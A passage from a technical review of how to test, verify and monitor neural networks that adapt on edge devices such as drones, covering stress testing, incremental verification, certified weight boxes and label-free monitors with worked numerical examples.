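$$\hat P_{fail} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose dense fog affects 1 flight in 10,000 and a drone crashes in 1% of those flights. Ordinary simulation would need about a million flights to produce one such crash. If we instead simulate 10,000 flights and put fog in half of them, about 50 will crash. To correct for the extra fog, we weight each crash by fog's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency (0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002), which gives an estimated rate of one fog crash per million flights. If fog is actually ten times as common as we assumed,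 the estimate is ten times too low. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that such methods typically need validated models or detailed data.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats the search as a game for a reinforcement-learning program. At each step of a simulation, the program chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. It scores well if the run ends in a failure and the disturbances were likely ones, so over many runs it learns to cause crashes with ordinary bad luck rather than freak events. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

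$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t \in E$$

where $a_t$ are the disturbances, $s_t$ the states of the simulation and $E$ the set of failures.

Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions with a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search often settles on failures no system could avoid and keeps finding the same kinds. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search.

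Directed testing doesn't put an upper limit on how often failures occur. If 30 of 100 directed runs end in a crash, the crash rate in service is not 30%, because the search was designed to cause crashes. If none do, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the runs were not a random sample of real flights. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in 10 million, that is only a lower limit on the total crash probability, because thousands of other paths could also end in a crash.

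Lee's differential version is probably the most useful for updates. It searches for conditions in which one system fails and another does not, so engineers can look specifically for failures that an update introduced.

### Testing a system that changes

One accuracy figure is a poor summary of a system that improves, collapses and recovers during a test. Pittorino and Roveri propose a minimum checklist for reporting such tests, shown here with a possible entry for the drone.

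| Item | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| Shifts | fog from minute 10 to minute 20 of each half hour, for 20 rounds |
| Constraints | 100 ms per image, air at 45 °C, a fixed energy budget |
| Permitted changes | retrain scales and shifts; reset on an alarm |
| Signals that trigger changes | a sharp rise in average uncertainty, with its threshold |
| Results over time | accuracy, running cost, cost of changes and budget violations |
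| Protocol | no labels during the flight; separate images for scoring |
| Baselines | the frozen model on the same stream |

A declared schedule of shifts matters because a method that copes with gradual fog may fail when fog arrives suddenly. Comparing the adapting model with a frozen baseline shows whether adaptation helped. It also makes it easier to separate environment drift, which affects both models, from learning drift, which affects only the adapting one.

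Pittorino and Roveri also suggest measuring recovery. Time-to-Recover is how long the system takes to return to within a chosen margin of its earlier performance, and Energy-to-Recover is how many joules it uses in that time. They allow measurement to start either when conditions change or when the system detects the change. The drone that took 15 s to detect a change and 70 s to update its model would have a Time-to-Recover of 85 s from the change or 70 s from detection. On a board drawing 10 W, its Energy-to-Recover would be 850 J or 700 J. The longer time is the relevant one for safety because the drone is already flying with an outdated model before it detects the change.

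Neither measure shows how badly the model performed before it recovered, so testers should also report its performance in the worst interval. In dense fog, even a well-adapted model may never regain its clear-weather accuracy. Its recovery time would then be infinite, even if it did much better than the frozen model.

The proposed Stability Score measures how much performance and budget violations vary under repeated shifts. It needs to be read alongside the accuracy figures, since a fully collapsed model can be very stable.

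Such tests can also put a statistical bound on the failure rate if testers draw the schedules at random from the conditions the drone will meet and start each run from the same weights. If 300 runs produce no dangerous failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such schedules cause one. This bound covers the updates the drone makes during a run, but not a change to the adaptation rule or a flight longer than the runs.

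## Can an update be proved safe before it is installed?

Engineers can prove an update safe before installing it if they can state the requirement exactly and the network, or the part that changes, is small. They can verify the updated model, reusing parts of the previous proof to save time, or they can certify a range of weights before release and have the device keep every later update within that range. Certifying a range suits edge devices better because nearly all the computation happens before release. Both proofs cover only the inputs named in the requirement. A device usually adapts because its inputs have changed, so the proof may not cover the new ones.

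### Proving a property of one network

A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an acceptable output. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all versions of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and the acceptable outputs are those with the right label. There are too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges of values.

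Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose numbers match the function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input can be anything from −5 to 3, and the output, a sum of two terms, must stay between −2 and 12. Over that input range, the first term lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 3, so the verifier bounds their sum between 0 and 13. Because 13 is above the limit of 12, these bounds don't show whether the output stays within the allowed range.

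The property still holds. The bounds allow a sum of 13 because they let the two terms vary independently, but reaching 13 would require $x$ to be −5 and 3 at once. The verifier therefore splits the inputs into two cases. From −5 to −1 the output lies between 2 and 10, and from −1 to 3 it lies between 0 and 5. Both ranges satisfy the property, which completes the proof.

Images have too many pixels for this kind of splitting, so verifiers usually split on the ReLU units instead. One case assumes a unit's input is negative and the other assumes it is not. In each case the unit becomes a linear function that the verifier can bound exactly. Twenty undecided units could produce about a million cases. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. To reduce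 the work, verifiers choose splits that tighten the bounds a lot and drop a case as soon as its bounds settle it.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports running a verifier on networks of 300 to 9,508 neurons, using a 64-core processor with 128 GB of memory. These sizes were not an upper limit even in 2023, because the difficulty of verifying a network depends on much more than its size. The 300-neuron networks, built for aircraft collision avoidance, needed search trees averaging 285 nodes for one set of updates, because their properties cover wide ranges of inputs. The 9,508-neuron network had been trained in a way that makes it easier to verify, and its properties covered only small changes to individual images of digits.

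A drone's obstacle detector is harder to verify because it is usually larger and because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a branch. A verifier could prove that the detector still recognises the branch in one photograph when the brightness varies slightly, but that gives little assurance that it will recognise a different branch.

### Reusing the old proof

Suppose an update changes the weight −2 in the small network to −2.5. At $x=-5$ the output is then 12.5, and the property is false. The old proof doesn't rule this out, because the verifier calculated every bound with the old weight. Converting a network's weights to 8 bits, a routine step for small devices, also counts as an update in this sense. Most verifiers start from scratch after each update, although much of the old work may still be useful.

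*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which an updated network does not need a full new proof. The old proof contains, for each layer, a region that holds every value the layer can produce. If each updated layer still maps the region before it into the region after it, the old conclusion stands. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel. If a layer fails, the verifier enlarges its region and carries the larger region forward through the network until the result fits inside a later layer's old region. If it never fits, the whole network needs a new proof.

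A similar shortcut works when the weights stay the same but the inputs cover a wider range. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, two inputs could each vary from −1 to 1, and the old proof relied on one neuron staying at or below 12. When the inputs could rise to 1.1, simple range arithmetic gave a bound of 12.4 for that neuron, which was too high. An exact calculation over just the first two layers gave a bound of 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applied.

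The method was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. Checking a wider range of inputs took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time, and checking new weights took 4.19% to 37.52%. However, the tools could not handle the whole network, so the verification excluded the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image. The proof therefore covers how the car steers given certain features, but not whether an image of the track produces the right features.

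Ugare and colleagues save the tree of case splits instead. Their tool, IVAN, removes the splits that barely improved the bounds and starts verifying the updated network from those that remain. In the best case, this cut verification time from 75.5 s to 1.7 s, a 43-fold speed-up. The average speed-up was 2.4-fold for image classifiers and 3.8-fold for the collision-avoidance networks.

Those updates only reduced the weights to 16 or 8 bits, which changes a network less than long retraining might. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2%, reusing the old proof was still faster than verifying from scratch for all five image classifiers. At 10%, it was slower for four of the five, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. To benefit from an old proof, a device should therefore check its updates often, while they are still small.

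Elsaleh and colleagues reuse a different part of the proof, the combinations of active and inactive units that the verifier has found impossible. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster, but only for narrower questions about the same network. New weights can make an impossible combination possible, so these results don't carry over to an updated network.

### Checking while the device runs

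Wei and Liu propose verifying the network during operation, each time its inputs or weights change. Each proof then needs to cover only the current inputs and model, whereas a proof before release would have to cover every input and every model the device might ever have. The device uses the network's output only after the check succeeds. If the check finds a violation, the device has to stop and repair the network.

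To save time, the method keeps the old case splits and replaces each weight with a small interval. In the tiny network, the weight −2 could become the interval from −2.1 to −1.9. The outputs then lie between 1.9 and 10.5 in one case and between 0 and 5.1 in the other, which are all acceptable. Any update that keeps the weight in this interval needs no new calculation. When the weight approaches either end of the interval, a second process prepares an interval around its new value.

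Wei and Liu tried this on a four-layer network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The network predicts a person's movements from their recent velocity, as a robot working nearby might need to. The table shows the average time for one check.

| What changes | From scratch | Keeping the case splits | With all shortcuts | Share of inputs proved safe, from scratch and with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
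| Range of inputs | 11.2 s | 2.4 s | 0.95 s | 99.9%, 97.0% |
| All weights | 11.6 s | 3.9 s | 0.43 s | 93.7%, 93.1% |
| Last layer only | 11.4 s | 3.9 s | 0.12 s | 94.4%, 93.7% |

When the weights changed, the verifier reached no conclusion for about 6% of the inputs even without shortcuts (last column), so the device would need something else to rely on for those inputs, such as a fallback controller. A check of 0.43 s is fast enough if the device keeps using the old weights during the check. But for an image classifier, the same shortcuts only reduced the time from 75 s to 7.8 s, and a small board that also has to run the model and meet its deadlines would probably need much longer.

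### Certifying a range of weights in advance

Engineers can avoid verification on the device altogether by certifying the interval before release and never moving it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* develops this idea for whole networks. It defines a locally invariant domain as a connected region $T$ of possible weight settings that contains the current weights and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T$$

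Here $\phi$ measures the error that a model with weights $\theta'$ makes on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The average runs over the old data, and $\delta$ is the largest average error the engineers will accept. A region containing only the current weights qualifies if the current model's average error is at most $\delta$, but it permits no learning, so engineers want the largest region they can certify.

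For example, a model with two weights, 1.0 and 0.5, might be required to give a positive score on the input (1, −1). The score is the first weight minus the second, which is 0.5. If an update can change each weight by at most 0.2, the lowest possible score is 0.1, when the weights are 0.8 and 0.7. Any update within this limit is therefore safe.

Now suppose the device learns from new data and proposes the weights (0.7, 0.9). These would score −0.2. Before installing them, the device moves each weight to the nearest value inside its interval:

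$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\theta_i,\ \theta_i^L),\ \theta_i^U\big)$$

where $\theta_i^L$ and $\theta_i^U$ are the lower and upper limits for weight $i$. The result is (0.8, 0.7), which scores 0.1.

| Weights | Score on (1, −1) | In the box? |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5), original | 0.5 | yes |
| (0.7, 0.9), proposed | −0.2 | no |
| (0.8, 0.7), after clipping | 0.1 | yes |
| (0.7, 0.1), another proposal | 0.6 | no |

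The last row shows that clipping can also change safe updates. The proposal (0.7, 0.1) is safe, but it lies outside the box, so the device would install (0.8, 0.3) instead.

Ugare and colleagues derive a related limit for updates that change only the last layer. The old case splits remain sufficient if the overall size of the change is smaller than the proof's safety margin divided by the largest possible size of the layer's input. In this example the limit is $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35, and the proposal (0.7, 0.9) exceeds it with a change of size 0.5.

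Clipping takes almost no time, needs no labels on the device, and works whether the update came from entropy minimization, a user's corrections or data planted by an attacker. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as updates accumulate, unlike the accuracy of the adaptation method ETA. If engineers certified a box for a detector and clipped ETA's updates to stay inside it, accuracy on the original data could never fall below the certified level. But ETA and Tent also replace the stored normalization statistics, so the box would have to limit those too.

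### How to find the box

For a real network, the calculation uses the same range arithmetic as ordinary verification, except that the inputs are fixed examples and the weights vary. Passing the ranges through the network costs at most four times as much as an ordinary prediction. This gives, for each example, a limit on how badly any model in the box could do. The search for a large box $T$ is then

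$$\max_{T}\ |T| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{worst}(T, x_i, y_i) \le \delta$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the box and $\phi_{worst}$ the limit for example $i$. The software alternates between widening the intervals and raising a penalty whenever the average error limit exceeds $\delta$. Because plain accuracy jumps from right to wrong, the search uses a smooth substitute, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The final certificate uses true accuracy.

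The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. In one run reported in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best learning had appeared early. The later growth seems to have come mostly from weights that hardly affect the output. The method therefore saves several boxes as the box grows, and an update can use whichever is nearest or gives the best result on the new data.

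On a machine with two Nvidia L40 GPUs, finding the boxes for a small digit classifier took about 13 s. Training on two tasks took 43 s in total, compared with 16 s without protection. The search only has to be done once, and the manufacturer can do it. Afterwards, the device only has to store two limits for each weight it may change.

### Experiments on images and text

The digit classifier had two convolutional layers and one other layer, and it learned the ten digits two at a time. Ordinary training on such a sequence causes catastrophic forgetting. Clipping kept accuracy on earlier digits above the certified level, and average accuracy was competitive with that of established methods that offer no guarantee.

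For larger models, the experiments certified only the last part of the network. In ResNet18, an image network, the early layers stayed frozen after the first task. In the text experiments, large language models turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and only the linear layer that classified those numbers could change. This layer first learned to detect hate speech in one dataset and then adapted to five others. It kept a useful certified accuracy on the first dataset, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new one.

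These results are encouraging for devices that retrain only their last layer, but they don't show that the method can certify useful changes throughout a large network. Range arithmetic loosens the bounds at every layer, and intervals on early weights loosen them most because their effects pass through every later layer. In a deep network, the certified intervals for the early layers can become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen. This is a problem for adapting to fog or blur, since Tent and similar methods adjust scales and shifts throughout the network.

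### Experiments on control policies

The same approach works for a policy, the part of an agent that chooses its actions. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts with a list of hazardous states and the actions that are safe in each, then finds a box of weights in which the policy's preferred action is safe in every hazardous state. This is stricter than a limit on average error, and it requires no sampling because the list is complete.

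To make the search possible, they replace "the preferred action is safe" with a smooth condition on probabilities. If a state has $M$ safe actions, their total probability must exceed

$$\frac{M}{1+M}$$

If three actions are safe and one is unsafe, the policy must give the safe actions a combined probability of more than 75%. At least one safe action then has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less, so the preferred action must be safe. The condition is cautious because it also rejects some policies that would choose safely, such as one that gives the safe actions 40%, 15% and 15% and the unsafe action 30%.

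Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrains on a second lake with the holes in different places. The table gives the results on a 4×4 grid, averaged over ten runs.

| Method of retraining | Hazardous states with a safe choice, old lake | Policies that avoided the holes, old lake | Success on the new lake |
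|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 6 of 10 | 100% |
| Clipping to the certified box | 100% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The unprotected policies still chose safe actions in 88% of the hazardous states, but nine of the ten fell into a hole on the old lake. Their routes evidently passed through the few states where they had become unsafe. An average over states would have hidden these failures, so a guarantee for every state is much more valuable for a controller than a high average.

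On an 8×8 grid, clipping again kept the agent safe in every hazardous state on the old lake, but success on the new lake fell to 88%, while the other methods still reached 100%. The certificate doesn't cover the new lake, so it doesn't stop the agent from falling into a new hole. The agent also received a signal identifying the lake, which a drone flying from a field into a wood would not have. In a second game without such a signal, clipping still preserved safety on the old task, and the agent learned the new task as well as it did with unprotected retraining.

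A drone is a much harder case than a grid. Its position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list every state, and Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work. Their definition of an unsafe action also covers only the next step. The drone from the first section needs 0.57 s to swerve, which is about 28 steps for a controller that acts every 20 ms. When a collision is one step away, the drone has no safe action left, so the list would have to mark states as unsafe much earlier. To cover requirements over several steps, Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the list from a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions.

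### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified box protects behaviour on the old data, but a device usually adapts because the data have changed. Suppose the input in the two-weight example shifts from (1, −1) to (1, −1.2). The original weights give a score of 0.4, which is still right. The clipped update (0.8, 0.7) satisfies the certificate but gives −0.04, which is wrong.

The tumour detector that collapsed at a new hospital could fail in the same way. A minimum accuracy requirement would prevent it from answering "no tumour" to every image from the original hospital, where that answer would often be wrong. But it could still give that answer to every image from the new hospital, because the certificate doesn't cover images from there. Engineers still need to test or monitor the model under the new conditions.

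The certificate also depends on a finite sample of the old data. For accuracy, *Provably Safe Model Updates* corrects for this by requiring the worst average error on $N$ held-out examples to be at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. At 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. To guarantee 90% accuracy from 1,000 examples, every model in the box must therefore reach 93.9% on them. The examples must be independent draws from the old conditions, and they should play no part in choosing the box, or the search may find a box that happens to suit them.

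One good sample then covers every update the device will ever make, which is much better than restarting the count of test hours each night. But it can't establish the very low error rates needed for safety. Even if every model in the box classified all the examples correctly, the rule of three would require 3 million examples to show an error rate below one in a million. At 30 images a second, that rate would still allow about one error every nine hours.

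The box may also leave too little room to learn. Suppose the two-weight model must now also give a positive score on (−1, 1.1). The weights (1.05, 1.0) meet both requirements, scoring 0.05 on each input. But any box that contains both these weights and the original (1.0, 0.5) also contains (1.0, 1.0), which scores zero on the old input. So no certified box can allow this update, even though it is safe. Shapes in which one weight's allowed range depends on the other's value could include the update, but they are harder to compute with.

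In the digit experiments, a model limited to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. Freezing the weights that mattered most for the first pair raised accuracy to at most 39%. When the engineers had some examples of the second pair in advance, they could identify the weights that mattered most for it and leave them free. Accuracy then rose to 73%, with 82.5% of the weights frozen.

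Protecting several tasks leaves even less room to change the weights, because each new box can only shrink the region the earlier boxes allow. A device can recover some of that room by storing old examples and using them to compute a new box around its current weights. The experiments stored 200 examples per task. By the formula above, a sample of that size needs a correction of 8.7 points, which weakens the guarantee. Examples from future conditions would help more, but a manufacturer can supply them only for changes it expects, such as fog or snow.

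## Can a device detect without labels that its model has got worse?

A device can often detect without labels that its model has got worse, but no current method guarantees that it will. The best monitors limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole deployment, however often they check, but not the probability of missing a real decline or noticing it too late. Instead of labels, each monitor uses something the device can measure, such as the model's uncertainty or the machine's own motion, so it misses any error that does not affect that measurement.

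Changes in the inputs are the easiest thing to measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that input checks need no labels but may detect shifts that don't affect performance. The first snow of winter would trigger such a check even if the drone's detector handled snow well. Input checks also miss learning drift, which can happen without any change in the inputs.

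### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A typical statistical test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. That is acceptable for a single check. But if a device tests fresh data every second, the chance of getting through the first 14 s without a false alarm is only $0.95^{14}$, or 49%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, gives the example of an engineer who runs such a test daily. Over a year, false alarms are almost certain even if the model is stable, and the engineer should expect about 18 if the 365 checks are independent.

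A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each check, that are all correct at once with a stated probability:

$$P\big(\bar R_t \ge L_t \ \text{for every } t\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\bar R_t$ is the model's true average error up to check $t$, $L_t$ is the lower bound calculated from the data so far, and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability that any bound is wrong. An ordinary confidence interval has this property only for a single check chosen in advance.

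The simplest way to build a confidence sequence is to divide $\alpha$ among the checks. If check $t$ gets the share $\alpha/(t(t+1))$, the shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, and they never add up to more than $\alpha$. With $n$ independent images per check, the lower bound is the observed average minus

$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(t(t+1)/\alpha\big)}{2nt}}$$

With 32 images per check and an $\alpha$ of 15%, this margin is 7.2 percentage points after 25 checks, about twice the margin of an ordinary interval. The wider margin lets the device check after every batch for as long as it runs.

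### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence sequences to monitor models that adapt without labels. The monitor raises an alarm when the model's average error since release is clearly higher than its error before release.

Before release, engineers measure the error $\hat R_0$ on $N$ labelled images and add a margin for the sample size:

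$$U = \hat R_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha_0)}{2N}}$$

The true original error is below $U$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha_0$. (Schirmer and colleagues leave out the 2, which makes the bound more cautious.)

After release, the monitor needs a lower bound on the running error

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the model after its $k$-th update and $R_k(p_k)$ is its error rate under the conditions at that time. Since the device has no labels, it calculates an uncertainty score for each image, $u = 1 - \max_c p_c$, which is one minus the probability of the model's top answer. It flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold $\lambda_k$.

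Some flagged answers are right and some unflagged ones are wrong. The error rate is therefore the share of images flagged, minus the share flagged but right, plus the share unflagged but wrong. The device can count only the flagged images. To fill the gap, Schirmer and colleagues assume that the share flagged but right is no larger than it was before release plus the current share unflagged but wrong. It follows that

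$$\bar R_t \ \ge\ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P(u_k > \lambda_k)\ -\ P(u_0 > \lambda_0,\ \text{right})$$

The device can estimate both terms on the right, the first from its own stream and the second from the labelled images collected before release.

The threshold has to change with the model. Because Tent lowers the uncertainty scores, a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer images. After each update, the device runs the new model on the stored labelled images and chooses the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones. The measure it maximises is

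$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts flagged errors, $FP$ flagged right answers and $FN$ unflagged errors. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows what can happen without recalibration. When a smaller language model replaced a larger one, calibrating it on the old model's scores let the miss rate rise to 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Calibrating the new model on fresh data kept it at 9.9%.

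The monitor raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon$$

where $L_t$ is now the lower bound calculated from the flagged images and $\epsilon$ is the increase in error that the engineers will tolerate. If the assumption about uncertainty holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the allowances for the separate bounds. Schirmer and colleagues set this total at 20%.

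### The drone in fog

Suppose the drone's detector was wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled images before release. It flagged 12% of the 1,000 images, made up of 7% that it got wrong and 5% that it got right. With an allowance of 2.5%, the margin is 4.3 points, so $U$ is 14.3%. Adding a tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm line at 19.3%.

In thick fog, the model flags 40% of the images. The monitor subtracts the 5% that were flagged before release even though the model was right, another 4.3 points because that 5% is an estimate, and the margin $w_t$ for the images seen so far.

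| Batches of 32 images | Margin $w_t$ | Lower bound on the running error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 points | 10.6% | no |
| 4 | 13.8 points | 16.9% | no |
| 7 | 11.5 points | 19.2% | no |
| 8 | 11.0 points | 19.7% | yes |

The alarm comes after 256 images, or about 9 s at 30 images a second. But the method assumes independent images, and consecutive camera images are almost identical. If the drone can use only one image a second, the alarm takes more than four minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 10 m/s covers about 2.6 km.

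A long period of good performance makes the alarm much slower, because the test uses the average since monitoring began. If the drone first processes 1,000 batches in clear air, fog must last about 1,700 batches to trigger the alarm, compared with 8 if monitoring begins in the fog. Engineers can restart the average regularly, but each restart begins a new test that uses part of the false-alarm allowance.

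The monitor would also normally miss a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, however long the drone flew. The margins for the labelled images don't shrink during the flight, so the estimated error has to exceed 23.6% to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 labelled images instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 17.7%.

### What the experiments found

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods (Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT). They used ImageNet photographs with and without artificial noise, and two datasets whose images change over the years. Yearbook contains American school portraits, and the model learned to classify gender from pictures taken before 1970. FMoW-Time contains satellite images of land use. The results were the same for all four methods.

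| Stream | True error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without noise | within the tolerance | none |
| FMoW-Time, 2015 to 2017 | rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance | none |
| ImageNet-C, strongest noise | above the tolerance from the start | within 25 batches of 32 |
| Yearbook, 1970 to 2013 | rose above the tolerance | yes |

The alarms on ImageNet-C came quickly, partly because the noise was present from the first image, so the model had no earlier period of good performance to offset its errors. When the noise increased gradually, the monitor was only slightly slower than one that had the true labels. A cruder monitor, which treated the uncertainty score as the error, missed the decline on Yearbook with every method and raised a false alarm for CoTTA on clean ImageNet images.

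Schirmer and colleagues also made Tent collapse on purpose by using a very high learning rate. The model soon gave every image the same answer, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. Recalibration probably explains why the alarm was raised even though a collapsed model is usually confident. A model that gives a single answer is also wrong on nearly all the stored labelled images, so the best threshold flags almost everything.

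The monitor failed with T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the final layer. This layer holds a prototype for each class, a list of numbers that represents a typical example. Both methods rescale the prototypes at every step, which makes the uncertainty scores of different images more alike. The threshold could then no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the alarm stayed silent under severe noise. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the uncertainty with the distance from the image's features $f(x)$ to the nearest prototype $w_c$:

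$$g(x) = \min_c \lVert f(x) - w_c \rVert^2$$

This gave a much tighter bound. But the researchers needed the test stream's labels to see that the first score had failed, so engineers need to test the score with each adaptation method before release.

Recalibration takes a lot of processing time on a small device. If the drone's detector needs 60 ms per image, running it on 1,000 stored images takes a minute of processor time after every update. If it ran only in the 15 ms that the drone's schedule leaves free in every 100 ms, it would take almost seven minutes. Schirmer and colleagues report that 100 images worked nearly as well, but that is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which using 100 images would increase the margin on the original error from 6 to 19 points. They also suggest recalibrating less often, which seems safer if the updates are small.

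### Errors that leave no trace

The monitor's main weakness is that nobody can check its assumption about uncertainty without labels from the new conditions. In the experiments, the assumption nearly always held for adapting models, with small violations early in some streams. It failed throughout for the frozen model under the strongest noise, probably because the threshold never changed.

If the assumption fails, the monitor may raise false alarms. Suppose mist makes the drone's detector unsure about 40% of its images, although it is still right about 90% of them. The monitor flags the same share of images as in the fog example, so it also raises the alarm after eight batches, even though the model has not got worse.

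Missed alarms can happen even when the assumption holds. If the detector starts getting 40% of its images wrong but stays confident, it may still flag only 12%. The lower bound is then correct but too close to zero to be useful. If the collapsed tumour detector still worked on the stored images from the original hospital, it could go undetected in this way, just as it could satisfy a certificate.

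An average can also hide the most dangerous errors. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) argues that when an AI system proposes a change to monitoring rules, the new rule may have a high overall success rate and still fail systematically in the cases designers most want to protect. He therefore requires separate evidence for those cases. If 2% of a drone's images contain a person and the model starts to miss every one, the overall error rises by at most 2 percentage points, well within the tolerance. A device without labels would struggle to gather the separate evidence Lanotte requires, because it can't tell which images contain the people it missed.

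Schirmer and colleagues concede that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does far more harm than a false one, and suggest a looser limit on false alarms there. A few labels would also help. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes monitors that combine a small number of human labels with many automatic ones, which shortens the delay without raising the false-alarm limit. A fleet operator could have people label a small random sample of images each week. These labels would also show whether the model's uncertainty still tracks its error, but they would arrive too late to help a drone in the air.

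### Testing a physical safety condition

A monitor can test whether a moving machine is behaving safely instead of whether its model is accurate. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that assigns a danger value to every physical state. The value is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a machine that starts with a value of 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of staying safe.

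When engineers learn $B$ from data, the last condition may be false, or it may become false when the machine or its surroundings change. The monitor tests it by betting. It starts with a score of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier steps. It grows after the danger value has been rising and never exceeds $1/B(x_t)$, which keeps the score from going negative. The alarm sounds when the score reaches $1/\alpha$.

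If the certificate is valid, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected score never exceeds 1. The score can therefore reach 10 in at most 10% of runs. If it did so more often, a gambler who stopped at 10 would profit on average, which is impossible without a favourable bet. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the run lasts.

The cap on the stake limits how early the alarm can come. If the danger value only rises, the score can grow at most in proportion to it. With $\alpha$ at 10%, a danger value that starts at 0.05 therefore can't trigger the alarm until it reaches 0.5.

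Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm whose controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They added faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted how often the arm left its workspace. The arm stopped when the monitor raised an alarm.

| Alarm rule | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
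|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none needed | 83 of 180 |
| Constant threshold | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Lower threshold early in the run | 27% | 19 of 180 |

Neither rule raised an alarm in 30 fault-free runs. In some faulty runs, the arm left the workspace within two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. The false-alarm limits apply to each run separately, so a 10% limit would allow about 100 false alarms in 1,000 flights.

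An alarm means the certificate has probably failed, but the system may still be safe. In another test system, an added disturbance triggered the alarm in 47% of runs, but none of those runs left the safe region.

The monitor also needs accurate measurements. For the robot arm, $B$ used 134 numbers taken directly from the simulator, including the positions of objects. A drone would have to estimate its speed and its distance to obstacles. If the distance came from the same detector that the monitor is checking, a missed pole would leave the danger value low and the monitor would not raise an alarm. The drone therefore needs a separate sensor to measure distance, such as radar.

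### Learning a model of behaviour

A third approach describes the system's behaviour as a Markov model, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. Engineers can prove safety properties of such a model, but the proofs are useful only while the model matches reality. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests this match by betting against the model.

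In their example, a robot moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. A wind that the model doesn't include raises this to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. The monitor can bet on moves to the right by multiplying its score by 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. Under the model, the expected factor is at most

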